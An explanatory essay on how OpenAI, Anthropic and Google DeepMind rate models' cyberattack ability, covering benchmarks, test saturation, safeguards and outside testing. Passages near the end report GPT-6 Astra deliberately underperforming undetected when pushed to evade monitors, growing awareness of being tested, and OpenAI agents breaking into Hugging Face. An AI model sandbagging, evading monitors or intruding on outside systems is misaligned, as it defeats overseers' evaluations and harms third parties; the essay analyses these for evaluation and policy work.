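OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber ability in February 2026. In March, it extended the safeguards for that level to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). On the company's own cyber range, GPT-5.2-Codex had passed 8 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 in April.

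OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's higher score to its persistence, but still rated it High because it did poorly at finding and exploiting new flaws. The main evidence was VulnLMP, an internal test in which a model searches widely used, hardened software for flaws and tries to build attacks from them. GPT-5.5 searched for days and found credible flaws, some of which gave it partial control of a program. It never produced a complete attack by itself, mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

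This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could not reliably exploit new flaws in hardened software. OpenAI also concluded from it that the model could not attack a hardened target from start to finish. That inference is weaker, because an intruder can sometimes get through a well-protected network by combining configuration mistakes and stolen logins, without using any new software flaw.

UK AISI's assessment in the same system card is more relevant to whole attacks. The institute judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small company networks with weak security if it already had access. This judgement fits OpenAI's rating because such networks are far from hardened targets, but it doesn't rule out success against stronger defences.

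OpenAI's reason for the next family of models matched its definition more closely. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra could find flaws and build parts of attacks, but could not autonomously carry out complete attacks on hardened targets.

A model can help experts find very serious weaknesses and still be rated below Critical, because a Critical rating requires the model to work alone. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used a less restricted version of the model to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have chained them to escape the browser's sandbox.

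### How the Astra models reached Critical

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol received the same rating in November, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed this rating from those included only as background. The GPT-6 Astra system card contains the case for first moving a model from High to Critical, which rests mostly on attacks against individual programs.

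The table gives some of the evidence. The percentages for the first four tests come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the other figures come from OpenAI.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newly disclosed flaws in the same engine | 39.0% | 11.5% |
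| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in a wider range of programs | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Analyse compiled software without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

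Only CyScenarioBench, which Irregular ran, tests long attack scenarios. OpenAI's own fifteen-scenario range isn't among the tests that the company lists for this decision.

OpenAI's experts also gave the model real targets in a laboratory, including a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. The model had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It found previously unknown flaws in both targets and built working attacks from them. It went from an ordinary account to root on the operating system within 12 hours.

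These results match the definition's wording about new flaws much better than a range score could, but they don't fully settle the question. OpenAI's definition requires "many" systems, while OpenAI describes success against two targets and doesn't say how many it tried. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results can be correct if OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened".

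The rating still looks sensible as a precaution. In August, OpenAI announced that its early tests could not rule out Critical, and it strengthened its controls before reaching a final view. If a company waits for proof that a model is dangerous, it may use the model internally for weeks without the right protections.

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, after OpenAI had rated and released both Astra models. In those tests, the models completed a whole attack on a hardened network with no planted route, a kind of evidence that was limited in September.

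### When every new model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every new model passes it. A pass then says very little about which side of a threshold a model is on. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is above the threshold, and expects 99 percent of such models to pass. If r is the share of models below the threshold that also pass, the chance after a pass is

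P(above, given a pass) = (0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + r × 0.90)

A pass raises the chance from 10 percent to about 52 percent when r is 10 percent, but only to 10.4 percent when r is 95 percent. A failure on the saturated test would lower the chance to about 2 percent, but almost no model fails it.

OpenAI's older tests saturated within about a year. Scores on its capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 did so well on the challenges that OpenAI didn't run them on the Pro version. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI had relied on its capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench and the range. By September 2026 it had retired the first two as saturated, and it based the GPT-6 Astra rating on other tests.

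One replacement is to use flaws published after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built the newer ExploitBench set because it worried that the model had already seen the old flaws. On one of the old tasks, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. The model's score fell from 100 percent on the old set to 39 percent on the new one, probably partly because it had memorized some of the old flaws, although the new flaws may also be harder.

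New tests can saturate quickly too. SRE-Bench first appeared in the GPT-6 Astra system card, where the model already solved 99.2 percent of the tasks within four attempts. Tests on real software leave more room to measure improvement, because developers keep fixing flaws and some targets are extremely well protected. But they need experts, take many hours and can produce dangerous findings that testers can't publish straight away.

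Critical is the top level of the rating scale, so the next model can become much better at attacks without its rating changing. Release decisions then depend more on whether the safeguards work. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted such tricks less well in some tests, as Mowshowitz notes, and adjusted what they refuse.

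Harder tests also work only if the model tries. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. That doesn't show it would do so unprompted, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading for this reason. A low score from such a model is weaker evidence that it is below a threshold than the same score from an older model.

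### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has used network tests more directly as evidence about risk. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its safety policy had no formal threshold for cyber ability, and it based its argument about the model's risk on the model's failures on simulated networks. It later chose safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 partly by comparing that model with Mythos 5.

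Comparing models in this way avoids a fixed pass mark that every new model would soon exceed. It also gives the company more freedom to explain away an awkward result, because it hasn't committed in advance to what a given level of ability would require.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework defined a dangerous level of cyber ability and a lower alert level meant to give warning before a model reached the dangerous one. Each of the company's 50 challenges from the same year targets a bottleneck in an attack, so a model that makes one of these stages much easier can raise concern even if it can't complete an attack across a whole network.

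The three companies' numbers can't be used to rank their models, because the tests and scoring rules differ too much.

### Should release depend on these tests?

The best argument for tying release to test results is that the company decides what a result will require before it has a finished product to sell. Because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first offered the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. The rating also required protections inside the company, such as encrypting the model's files.

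The test results were only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that serious accident may have done as much as the threshold to persuade the company to slow down.

One objection to the present system is that the developer has too much control over it. OpenAI writes the definitions, chooses most of the tests and judges the results. Its Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and its leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Even if everyone is careful, a company with a valuable model ready for release has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

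Outside testers can reduce this problem if they get access early enough. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from biology. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, three weeks before release, and found that an early version with external filters switched off rarely refused a dangerous type of request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy only days before its release on 17 November, which left much less time to act on a surprising result.

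More outside testing also means more chances for a test to go wrong. After incidents during outside cyber tests, OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on their scope and when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards. Governments may be better placed than private testers to run the most dangerous tests because they can use secret information about real threats, but they also have reasons to keep the results secret.

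Some secrecy is justified. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that GPT-6 Astra attacked because their users might still be exposed, and its public account of the safeguards omitted details that could help attackers. It could still have published how many targets the model tried, how many attempts it made on each and how many succeeded. Those numbers would help attackers very little, and they would let outsiders check whether two successes support the claim about "many" hardened systems.
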